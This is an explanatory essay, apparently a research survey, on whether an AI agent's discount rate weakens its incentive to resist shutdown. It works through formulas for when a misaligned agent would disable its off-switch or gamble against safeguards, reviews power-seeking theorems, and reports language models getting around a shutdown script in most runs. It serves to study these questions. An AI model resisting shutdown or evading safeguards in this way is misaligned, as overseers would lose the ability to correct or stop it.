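# Time preference in AI agents: does impatience suppress self-defence, and does it survive rapid self-improvement?

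## What a discount rate is, and why it bears on self-defence

Time preference is the tendency to give an outcome less weight because it comes later. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of the field, dates its study as a distinct subject in economics to 1834. Economists usually express time preference as a discount rate, which works like an interest rate. An artificial agent that chooses actions by adding up expected rewards over time also needs a rule for how much later rewards count, and that rule is usually a discount.

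Discount rates matter to AI safety because they may affect how strongly a system resists being switched off. An AI system can do nothing for its goal once it is off, so almost any goal seems to give a capable system a reason to stop people from switching it off. But shutdown only takes away what the system would have achieved later, so this reason is weak if later achievements carry little weight in its choices. A designer might therefore hope to make an AI safer by making it impatient. It is far from obvious how much safer this would make it, or whether the impatience would survive a rapid rise in the system's own intelligence.

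### Factors, rates and half-lives

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. A step can be a second, a day or a year. In the standard form, exponential discounting, the agent multiplies by γ again for every further step, so a reward k steps away has weight γ^k. The discount rate, ρ (rho), expresses the same preference as a percentage, where γ = 1/(1 + ρ). A low factor, which is the same as a high rate, means the agent is impatient. An agent with γ = 0 gives no weight to anything beyond the present step, and researchers call such an agent myopic.

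A third measure, the half-life of utility, is often easier to picture. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals, and its half-life h is the delay after which an outcome counts half as much. Setting γ^h = 1/2 gives h = ln 2 / ln(1 + ρ).

At a discount rate of 10% a year, the discount factor is 1/1.1, or about 0.909, so a reward of 100 due in a year counts as about 91 today. The half-life is 0.693/0.0953, or about 7.3 years. The same conversions for some other agents follow, with the time step left unspecified.

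| Discount factor γ | Discount rate ρ | Half-life | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Value now of 1 per step for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 69 steps | 0.90 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 6.6 steps | 0.35 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1 step | 0.001 | 2 |

The last column is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). For the agent with γ = 0.5, all future steps together weigh only as much as the present one. The length of the step also matters a great deal. A factor of 0.99 is patient if applied once a year, but an agent that applies it every day gives a reward one year away a weight of only about 0.026.

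The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the exponential formula in 1937, but he did not claim that people behave this way. Frederick and colleagues object that his model compressed a century of psychological observation into one parameter, and they separate two ideas that the parameter combines. They use "time discounting" for any reason for caring less about a later consequence, including the chance that it never arrives. They use "time preference", also called pure time preference, only for a preference for utility now over the same utility later. John Rae, whose 1834 book opened the subject, had already described a case of time discounting in the broader sense. He wrote that sailors and soldiers spend freely because they may not live to enjoy their savings, and that the same people live economically once they settle somewhere healthy.

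If an AI only looks impatient, because it expects a shutdown or predicts the future badly, its behaviour can change as soon as its circumstances or predictions do. Pure time preference is part of the AI's goal, so those changes alone would not remove it. Samuelson's single number suits machines better than people in one respect, because a programmer can write γ directly into the quantity that an agent maximises.

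### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Exponential weights fall by the same proportion at every step, but human choices mostly do not fit that pattern. In a 1981 experiment described by Frederick and colleagues, Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need later to match $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Discounting that starts steep and then flattens is called hyperbolic, after functions such as 1/(1 + t). The evidence for it in people is strong, but some findings complicate it. When Frederick and colleagues left out studies with horizons of a year or less, the decline in rates vanished. Daniel Read also found in 2001 that people discount more in total when an experimenter divides a period into shorter intervals, which can produce the same pattern without hyperbolic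 discounting.

The practical difference is that hyperbolic weights can make an agent reverse its ranking of two options merely because time has passed. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a small example. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) An agent weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it will have to choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is one day away and counts as 16 × 1/2 = 8, while the 30 is two days away and counts as 30 × 1/3 = 10, so the agent prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 is available immediately and counts in full, while the 30 is one day away and counts as 30 × 1/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16, even though it has learned nothing new since Monday.

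An exponential agent cannot reverse its preference this way. On Monday it compares 16γ with 30γ², and on Tuesday it compares 16 with 30γ, which is the same comparison divided by γ. If γ is below 16/30, about 0.53, it prefers the 16 on both days; if γ is above that, it prefers to wait on both days. The hyperbolic agent reverses because it has no single γ. The weight it gives a reward falls by half over the first day of delay but only by a third over the second, so its effective factor between Tuesday and Wednesday is 0.67 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday. The first is above 0.53, so on Monday it prefers to wait, and the second is below 0.53, so on Tuesday it takes the 16.

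The economist Robert Strotz set out the general problem in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagined a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over some period and is free to reconsider later. In general, the person will not keep to the plan, even if everything turns out as expected. The problem arises when the weight given to an event depends on how far off it is. Strotz's example is the pleasure of drinking champagne next 26 September. If the date matters because it is his birthday, its weight stays the same as it approaches. But if its weight depends on how far off it is, that weight changes as the day draws near, and the old plan can stop being the best one.

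Strotz proved that, among these distance-based discounts, only the exponential one guarantees that the later self agrees with the earlier plan. Economists call such preferences time-consistent. Frederick and colleagues add that the rate must also stay the same from one period to the next. An agent that discounts exponentially, at 5% today and 10% tomorrow, will disagree with its past self just as the hyperbolic agent does. This condition is easy to overlook in economics, where rates are mostly assumed to be fixed, but less so in a system that may be changing itself.

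A person who fails to notice the conflict, in Strotz's account, becomes a spendthrift. One who does notice can bind the later self in advance, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, or can choose only plans that the later self will follow. (An AI might have the further option of rewriting its discount function.)

Apart from reversals, the shape of the curve also bears on self-defence, because an agent can be very impatient about the next step and still have a lot to lose in the long run. An agent with hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t) and one with exponential weights at γ = 0.5 both halve the value of a reward one step away, so a test that offered only "now or one step later" could not distinguish them. At a hundred steps, the hyperbolic weight is still about 0.01, while the exponential weight is about 10^-30. For a steady reward of 1 per step, the exponential agent's discounted total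 never exceeds 2, while the hyperbolic agent's total passes 7 within a thousand steps and keeps growing without limit.

### Survival, goals and resources as investments

The argument that most goals lead to self-defence comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, uses a chess-playing robot as an example. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets someone switch it off. If somebody rewrites its goal, its future self will pursue the new goal instead of the old one. Space, time, energy and matter help with nearly every goal, including chess. So the robot resists shutdown,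 guards its goal and gathers resources, though the only aim it was given is chess. Omohundro plainly found the first of these steps obvious. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it, though some very clever adults still objected.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). He distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help achieve the final ones. His "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include self-preservation, protecting final goals from change, and acquiring resources. He allows for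 exceptions. An agent might alter its own goals to win a partner's trust, and one that arrives late among equally powerful rivals may find no resources worth the effort of acquiring. He also thinks that for software, which can copy itself, the survival of the goal matters more than the survival of any particular machine.

Bostrom's case for self-preservation assumes that the agent's final goal "extends some way into the future", a condition that usually gets too little notice. If the goal doesn't extend into the future, surviving won't help the agent achieve it.

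Put this way, each of the three behaviours is an investment. Resisting shutdown takes effort now, and often a risk of detection, in exchange for the rewards of the steps that follow. Guarding a goal means spending resources on security so that later actions still serve the present goal. Gathering resources is investment in the ordinary sense: the chess robot that spends the afternoon acquiring computers plays less chess that afternoon and better chess afterwards. If the cost C falls now and the benefit B arrives d steps later, the investment pays when

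γ^d × B > C.

Suppose an investment of 1 returns 20 ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, the agent values that return at about 7 and invests. With γ = 0.7, it values the return at about 0.56 and does not invest. The break-even factor is about 0.74. Impatience can therefore stop an agent from making a profitable investment. Bostrom acknowledges this in a footnote, where he lists a very high discount rate among the reasons why an all-powerful AI might decline to develop some technology.

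Under this inequality, a short enough delay or a large enough benefit makes the investment worthwhile at any γ above zero. If the agent gives up nothing by investing, any benefit is enough. Bostrom gives an example of this last case, an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count if it had no better use for its time.

Discounting the far future does not by itself stop an AI from expanding. Resources gathered then are worth almost nothing today, but Bostrom points out that the investment needed to gather them also lies in the far future. The same factor shrinks both, so the only delay that matters is the one between investment and return. If a space probe takes 1 unit of resources to launch and returns 3 units ten steps later, an agent with γ = 0.9 will launch it now, and will launch another like it a hundred steps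 from now, for the same reason.

### What a rise in intelligence might change

The first question is therefore whether an impatient AI discounts the future steeply enough that self-defence is not worthwhile, given what it must give up to defend itself and how soon the benefit arrives. The second is what happens under rapid self-improvement, in which an AI raises its own capability quickly and each gain helps with the next. This might change the discount rate itself, or it might leave the rate alone and change the options available to the AI. In the example above, the agent with γ = 0.7 turned down a benefit of 20 that lay ten steps away. If greater skill let it collect the same benefit after three steps, the discounted value would be about 6.9, and the agent would accept the benefit even though its discount rate had not changed.

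Bostrom's other thesis, the "orthogonality thesis", suggests that intelligence alone would not remove impatience. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be unreasonable, but he could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is all that Bostrom means by intelligence. A steep discount rate is much less strange than this indifference. Miller and Yampolskiy reach a similar conclusion from economics, where an agent counts as rational if its preferences are complete and orderly and it acts on them. That definition does not specify how much weight the agent should give the future. These arguments concern what is possible, and they do not settle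 what a particular AI would do to its own preferences once it could edit them.

An AI's discount rate is different from the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes for each model it evaluates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes with a given reliability. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error running from under two hours to more than twenty. This figure measures the difficulty of the work, not the time the model spends on it, which is usually much shorter, or how much the model values later outcomes. A system could complete a task that would take an expert engineer a week and still give no weight to what happens after the task ends. A crude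 planning program that discounts the future very little (γ = 0.9999) might fail at anything that takes a person ten minutes. Longer time horizons are therefore evidence about which investments an AI could carry out, but not about its discount rate.

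## An agent that can pay to disable its off-switch

Self-defence is easy to quantify with an off-switch, because an agent that is switched off loses only its later rewards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The game lasts a single round, so the robot's patience makes no difference, and there is no penalty for bypassing the human. The paper mentions adding such a penalty as a possible extension.

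In the preprint *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks when a self-interested AGI would seize control from people instead of cooperating with them. His model includes both a cost and a long future. The resulting formula contains the agent's discount factor, so it shows directly how much difference impatience makes.

### The value of complying and the value of resisting

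The agent earns a reward r at every step while it runs. While people control it, they have a fixed chance p at each step of shutting it down permanently, after which it earns nothing. The agent can resist at any step. Resisting subtracts C from its reward once, always succeeds, and permanently removes the risk of shutdown. Saklakov uses the word "confront" for this, which covers anything from disabling an off-switch to evading oversight to taking over by force. He calls the agent misaligned, meaning that its reward includes no penalty for harming or disobeying people.

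Suppose the agent complies. It collects r at the first step. It has a 1 − p chance of still running at the second step, and it discounts that step by γ, so the second reward counts as γ(1−p)r. The third counts as γ²(1−p)²r, and so on. These terms add up to

V(comply) = r / (1 − γ(1−p)).

If the agent resists at the first step, it pays C and earns nothing else during that step. From the second step onwards it collects r every time, with no risk:

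V(resist) = −C + γr / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, complying is worth about 50 steps of reward and resisting is worth 99 steps minus the cost. Complying would be worth 100 if nobody could shut the agent down, so a 1% risk removes about half of the value of this agent's future. The effect is this large because the risk compounds over time as the discount does, and the two are about equal here.

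The agent could also comply for a while and resist later. Complying for one step and then resisting is worth r + γ(1−p)V(resist), which is less than V(resist) exactly when V(resist) is greater than V(comply). So if resisting is worthwhile at all, the agent should do it immediately, and Saklakov treats the choice as one between resisting immediately and never resisting. He acknowledges that this would not hold for an agent that could make resistance easier or more reliable by waiting.

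### The highest cost worth paying

The agent is indifferent when the two values are equal. Measuring the cost in steps of reward (r = 1), the highest cost worth paying is

C* = γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p)).

For γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, this comes to 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. If a step is a day, the agent would give up almost seven weeks of reward to eliminate a 1% daily risk of shutdown. Saklakov compares this agent with two less patient ones that face much higher risks.

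| γ | p | Highest cost worth paying | Actual cost | Gain from resisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 48.75 | 1 | +47.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 48.75 | 50 | −1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.74 | 3 | +0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.74 | 5 | −1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.33 | 1 | −1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The agent with γ = 0.9 faces ten times the first agent's risk but would pay only about a thirteenth as much. The agent with γ = 0.5 would not resist even if resistance had no cost and it faced a 50% chance of shutdown at every step. Saklakov calls this last case roughly indifferent, which understates his result. Complying is worth 1.33 steps of reward to that agent and resisting would lose it a quarter of that, while elsewhere he counts a gain of 5% as significant.

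The most reward an agent would give up to disable its off-switch rises very quickly as γ approaches 1. At p = 0.01, complying is never worth more than 100 steps of reward, because a compliant agent runs for only 100 steps on average, while the value of a safe future grows without limit. An agent with γ = 0.999 would give up as many as 908 steps of reward, and one with γ = 0.9999 about 9,900.

Saklakov represents an aligned agent as one for which C is so large that the agent never gains by resisting, for instance because its values count harming people as an enormous loss. But a penalty that is merely large deters an agent only up to some level of patience. A penalty worth 1,000 steps of reward would deter the agent with γ = 0.999 but not the one with γ = 0.9999. A designer who relies on such a penalty also has to make sure that the agent doesn't become more patient.

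Independent work supports the direction of this result, though not the particular numbers. Thornley (2024) proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that if agents' preferences meet certain conditions, those patient enough to be useful will accept losses early on to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button later. More patient agents will accept larger losses.

Saklakov also works out how patient an agent must be to resist when C = 0. The threshold is

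γ* = (1 − √p) / (1 − p).

This simplifies, because 1 − p equals (1 − √p)(1 + √p). Cancelling the common factor leaves γ* = 1/(1 + √p). Since γ = 1/(1 + ρ), the critical discount rate is √p, and the agent resists if its discount rate is lower than that. At a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the critical rate is 10% per step, which corresponds to γ = 0.909. At a risk of 0.01%, it is 1%. If shutdown is certain at the next step, the critical rate reaches its maximum of 100%, so an agent with γ below 0.5 never resists in this model.

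That last result is strange because the agent lets people switch it off even though resisting supposedly requires no sacrifice. With γ = 0.4, it still gives some weight to the next step, and it will lose every later reward once it's off.

### Costly defence and free defence

This happens because resisting takes a step even when C = 0. In Saklakov's formula, an agent that resists earns its first reward one step later than an agent that complies, so it gives up the current step's reward. He writes that a short-sighted agent would rather take its chance of a reward now than "waste a turn" on a future it mostly discounts. If γ is below 0.5, all future rewards together are worth less to the agent than one step's reward now, so it never resists.

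Losing a step is a reasonable assumption if resisting means a struggle that interrupts the agent's work. It is less reasonable if the agent can disable the switch with one command while it carries on with its task. In that case the agent keeps the current reward, and the value of resisting becomes −C + r/(1−γ). The highest cost worth paying, again in steps of reward, is then

C* = γp / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−p))).

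This is exactly one step of reward more than in Saklakov's version, and the difference matters a lot to an impatient agent. The new expression is positive whenever γ and p are both positive. So if C = 0, every agent that gives any weight to the next step will resist, however small the risk of shutdown.

Impatience still limits how much reward the agent will give up to disable the switch. At p = 0.01, an agent with γ = 0.5 would give up at most 0.02 of a step's reward, while one with γ = 0.99 would give up to 49.75 steps' reward, about 2,500 times as much. Even if shutdown is certain at the next step, the agent with γ = 0.5 will give up no more than one step's reward, because all its later rewards together are worth only that much to it. Impatience therefore strongly suppresses self-defence that requires giving up reward, but it does not suppress self-defence when disabling the switch requires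 no sacrifice.

The time that resistance takes also matters, because it sets the length of a step in Saklakov's model. Suppose the risk of shutdown is 1% a year and the agent loses only the reward it would have earned while resisting. If resisting takes a year, the critical discount rate, above which the agent complies, is 10% a year. If resisting takes a hundredth of a year, a little under four days, the risk per step is only about 0.01% and the critical rate is about 1% per step, which compounds to about 170% a year. An agent with a discount rate of 100% a year would therefore comply in the first case and resist in the second, although its annual risk of shutdown is the same. Anything that lets the agent act faster, including an increase in its own skill, raises the critical annual rate in this way.

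Defence can even bring an immediate benefit. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper on robots that learn what a person wants by observing them, considers a proposal for making an AI indifferent to shutdown by compensating it with the reward it would have expected from carrying on. This AI accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off. But it might find another use for the hardware or computing power that the button takes up, and it would then avoid the button for the sake of that slight benefit. Impatience would not prevent this, because even a myopic agent, with γ = 0, would dismantle its off-switch if the parts were useful to it now and removing them did not interrupt its work.

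*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad does not find the original behaviour surprising, since the researchers had told the models to finish a task. The experiment did not measure any model's discount rate, but resisting took little effort, and it did not require patience because the next problem was only a step away.

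### When resistance can fail

Saklakov assumes that resistance always works. A real attempt might fail, and people would probably shut down an agent they caught trying. The agent would then lose the rewards it would have earned by complying, so the possibility of failure lowers the expected value of resisting.

To include this in the model, let q be the chance of success and suppose a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing. The value of resisting at C = 0 is then qγr/(1−γ) in Saklakov's version, or qr/(1−γ) if the agent keeps the current step's reward when it succeeds. The agent resists if this value is greater than the value of complying. The table below gives both versions for a 1% risk of shutdown per step.

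| γ | Highest cost worth paying, current reward lost | Highest cost worth paying, current reward kept | Chance of success needed, current reward lost | Chance of success needed, current reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | does not resist | 0.02 | does not resist | 99% |
| 0.9 | does not resist | 0.83 | does not resist | 92% |
| 0.99 | 48.75 | 49.75 | 51% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 908 | 909 | 9% | 9% |

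The values of C assume certain success, and the chances of success assume that C = 0. An agent with γ = 0.999 would take a gamble that fails nine times in ten, because people will almost certainly cut its future short otherwise, whereas an agent with γ = 0.5 would refuse a gamble that fails only one time in fifty. If an agent keeps the current reward, the chance of success it needs is ρ/(ρ + p), where ρ is its discount rate and p is the risk of shutdown. It needs even odds when its discount rate equals that risk, and near certainty when its discount rate is far above it.

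Impatience can therefore deter an attempt that has no direct cost, provided the attempt is risky. A safeguard that catches one attempt in ten would deter the agents with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, but not the two more patient ones. To deter the agent with γ = 0.999, a safeguard would have to catch more than nine attempts in ten. This protection may not last if the agent becomes more skilled. An agent with γ = 0.5 that can get past the safeguard 95% of the time has no reason to try, but it would try if its success rate rose to 99.5%, even with the same discount rate.

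The threshold for a very impatient agent also depends on when failure takes effect. The figures above assume that the agent loses its reward as soon as an attempt fails. If people don't react until the next step, the agent collects the current reward either way, and the chance of success it needs at γ = 0.5 falls from 99% to 98%. As γ approaches zero, the agent's choice depends only on its chance of still running one step from now, so it resists whenever the attempt is less likely to fail than the agent is to be shut down if it doesn't resist.

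### What the fixed numbers leave out

In Saklakov's model, the risk of shutdown, the cost of resisting it and the reward per step never change. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that none of them is plausibly constant if an AI could gradually build its own industry in space. The risk of shutdown would fall, without any conflict, as the AI came to depend less on equipment that people control. The cost of resisting would be especially high early on, when the AI still needed factories on Earth. The reward per step might be higher if the AI cooperated, because it would have access to capital and infrastructure that it couldn't easily replace. Potapov concludes that being far-sighted can strengthen the case for cooperating during this period, whereas in Saklakov's model it can only strengthen the case for resisting.

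Potapov's argument is qualitative, and the space industry he has in mind would take decades or perhaps a century to build. But his objection to fixed numbers does not depend on that industry, and Saklakov's formulas show how much it could matter. The agent with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01 would give up as much as 48.75 steps of reward to disable its off-switch. If it knew that the risk of shutdown would vanish after ten steps, it would give up only about 8. People who expect to trust a system more over time could therefore weaken its reason to resist by telling it so, if it believed them.

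A lower reward after resisting has the same effect on the calculation as a lower chance of success. In Saklakov's version with C = 0, the agent with γ = 0.99 would resist unless doing so cut its later rewards by about 49%. The agent with γ = 0.999 would resist even if it permanently lost 90% of them. So losing access to human infrastructure might well restrain a moderately patient agent, but it would restrain a very patient one only if it removed nearly all of the agent's later rewards.

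The model also assumes that running is better for the agent than being off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent for which the reverse is true, because its reward is zero in the shutdown state and negative everywhere else. Such an agent shuts down as soon as it can, since every further step is a loss. Greater patience only makes it give future losses more weight.

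A more serious limitation is that Saklakov's agent learns nothing from shutdown, because the probability p is the same whether it is doing its job well or badly. To the agent, a person pressing the switch is no different from lightning striking the power supply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot never does better by leaving the decision to such a human than by deciding for itself. But a robot does better by leaving the switch working if it is trying to do what the human wants, is unsure what that is, and expects the human to press the switch only when its plan is bad. Patience alone would not give this robot a reason to resist shutdown, because the future it would be protecting might be one it would not want if it knew more.

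Thorstad makes a related objection to other arguments that AI systems will resist shutdown. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could have very bad consequences, and an agent that cares about those consequences should take it into account. An agent that cares about people's preferences also has a reason to comply even if it would otherwise rather continue, much as a dog may drop food when its owner asks. Saklakov's misaligned agent, by definition, has neither reason. His thresholds describe how such an agent would behave, not how likely anyone is to build one.

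Saklakov's account of earlier results also calls for some caution. He states that, for almost all reward functions, the best policy for a misaligned agent is to resist, and that the exceptions are so rare as to have probability zero. One footnote credits this result to the 2017 version of *The Off-Switch Game*, and another credits it, in nearly the same words, to Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. But the main theorem of *The Off-Switch Game* gives conditions under which a robot leaves its off-switch alone. Turner and colleagues do prove that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments, but only for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. Their result also applies to "most" reward functions in a sense much weaker than "almost all". If the rewards in any given function are reassigned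 among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour avoiding shutdown as favour the alternative.

Saklakov's general claim also conflicts with his own formulas. In his model, an agent with γ = 0.4 and a positive reward never resists, whatever the risk, and its reward function is neither rare nor contrived. His thresholds do not depend on the general claim, because they follow from the two value formulas by a few lines of algebra.

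## What the theorems on power and shutdown say about patience

Saklakov's thresholds describe a single agent that earns the same reward at every step it runs. It is harder to say whether patience matters in the same way for agents with other goals. Turner and colleagues approach this question by counting how many of the possible ways to assign rewards in an environment favour staying on. Thornley assumes no particular goal and works out what follows from a few conditions on an agent's preferences.

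### Power as average achievable reward

Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts over time. Each process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the chance of each possible next state based only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the highest discounted total reward.

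They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. Money gives people power in this sense because it helps with many different goals, and a person in handcuffs has little power because most goals become harder to pursue. For a state s, the definition is

Power(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent can earn starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent is already in s and can't change it. The factor (1−γ)/γ turns the remaining total into a weighted average reward per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

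Since γ appears in the definition, the same state can give one agent a lot of power and another little. Suppose an agent can start in a hall or in a corridor. From the hall it can step into any of three rooms, all of which lead only to the same cellar, where it must stay for good. From the corridor it can step only onto a landing, which leads to three other rooms, any of which it can stay in for good. The hall offers more choice at the next step, but the corridor offers more in the long run.

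Suppose each place has a random reward between 0 and 1, except that the hall and the corridor have the same reward. A single random number averages 1/2, and the highest of three averages 3/4. The power of the hall is therefore (1−γ) × 3/4 + γ × 1/2, and the power of the corridor is (1−γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4.

| γ | Power of the hall | Power of the corridor | Share of random goals that favour the hall |
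|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.525 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.725 | 28% |
| near 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 25% |

The goals are the same in every row, so the discount factor alone causes the reversal. An impatient agent tends to go where it can use many things immediately, while a patient one accepts a poor next step to keep its long-run options open.

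Patience also changes which decisions matter most. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, the agent's power in the two states differs by at most 1−γ times the range of possible rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that limit is 0.01 for an agent with γ = 0.99 and 0.5 for one with γ = 0.5. A very patient agent can therefore lose little power by taking a step it can reverse. The steps that matter to it are the irreversible ones, which usually include shutdown.

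### Which results need a patient agent

The hall and the corridor each offer something that the other does not. Several of the theorems deal with easier comparisons, in which one state offers everything that the other does and perhaps more. The formal condition is that the list of possible futures from one state contains a copy of the list from the other, meaning that swapping the names of some pairs of states turns one list into part of the other. When this holds, the state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions, and under a further condition on which states the agent can reach, moving towards it tends to be optimal. Both results hold at every γ from 0 to 1. ("Most" has the weak sense described earlier.)

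The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose an agent can either shut down or carry on in its present job, where it could stay for good or later move elsewhere. In these models, being off is a state with its own reward, which the agent collects for ever. Swapping that reward with the reward for the present job pairs every goal that favours shutdown with one that favours carrying on. This holds for any discount factor γ, because the agent would reach either state at the same moment and could stay there for ever, so discounting affects both equally.

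Patience still affects the size of the majority of goals that favour carrying on. Suppose the agent could leave its present job for any of k other states and stay there, and that every reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The share of goals that favour carrying on is then 1/2 + γk/(2(k+2)), where γ is the discount factor, which is higher for a more patient agent.

| Other states available (k) | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
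|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 58% | 67% |
| 10 | 54% | 71% | 91% |
| 100 | 55% | 75% | 99% |

Going from one alternative to a hundred hardly changes how often the agent with γ = 0.1 prefers shutdown, because it gives little weight to the time when it could use them. With γ = 0.99, the agent rarely prefers shutdown after the same change. So a richer environment makes an agent with a random goal much more likely to prefer staying on, but mainly if the agent is patient.

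The condition that futures must match step by step is hard to satisfy in realistic environments, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They can relax it for an agent with γ = 1, which cares only about where it ends up. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of end points. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even if they are nothing like the game's score.

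Researchers have only partly settled how much of this holds when γ is slightly below 1. Turner and colleagues prove that power changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly gains power at γ = 1 also does so for values close enough to 1. They leave it to future work to show the same for the share of goals that make an action optimal. They also conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense.

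Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the shutdown result for any discount factor γ. In his example, taken from Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Thorstad concludes that most reward functions favour either room over shutdown at every γ. He notes in a footnote that the original passage relies on the result without discounting, which he omits to keep the mathematics simple.

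This simplification goes too far. Each room has an entrance where the agent cannot stay, whereas an agent that shuts down is in its permanent state after one step. The theorem that holds for every γ does not cover this comparison, because the futures do not match step by step. In a smaller version of the example, suppose the agent can either shut down or enter a single room, which has an entrance and two inner states where it can stay. Assign the rewards 1, 0.95, 0.8 and 0 to the off state, the entrance and the two inner states in every possible order, which gives 24 goals. At γ = 0.99, 16 of them favour the room and 8 favour shutdown. At γ = 0.5, 10 favour the room and 14 favour shutdown. Whenever the entrance has the reward of 0, the agent with γ = 0.5 shuts down, whatever the rewards of the inner states.

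Impatience can therefore turn a majority against shutdown into a majority for it if the agent must go through something unpleasant first to stay on. If the agent can carry on as it is, impatience only shrinks the majority towards one half. The off-switch model has a similar difference between defence that requires a sacrifice and defence that doesn't, although the agent's goal is fixed in that model.

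### Goals that fit the training

Developers do not pick an AI's goal at random from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for this by considering only "training-compatible" goals, those for which the agent's behaviour during training was already optimal. An agent can have many such goals. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to run to a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end fitted its training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

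Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that a trained agent reaches a new situation in which it can choose to shut down. They assume that no state it could reach from there appeared in training. Training therefore doesn't constrain the rewards of those states, and swapping the rewards of two of them turns one training-compatible goal into another. In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly. If the discounted number of visits to such a state is greater than 1, swapping its reward with that of shutdown turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that doesn't. If this is true of n states, at least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

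The discount factor determines how many states pass. Suppose the agent can reach a state d steps after its first move and then stay there. The discounted number of visits is γ^d/(1−γ). With γ = 0.5, this exceeds 1 only if d = 0, meaning the agent reaches the state on its first move. With γ = 0.9, the state can be up to 21 steps further on, and with γ = 0.99, up to 458. If the agent follows a path with one such stopping place at every step, n is 1, 22 and 459 for these three discount factors. The guaranteed share of goals for which the agent avoids shutdown rises from 50% to 96% and then to 99.8%.

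Krakovna and Kramar list the strong assumptions these figures depend on. The agent must learn a definite goal, and every goal compatible with its training must be equally likely. All rewards must be zero or positive, the discount factor must be high, and the new situation must have nothing in common with training. Krakovna and Kramar call for further research on how likely these assumptions are to hold.

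### Does counting goals predict anything?

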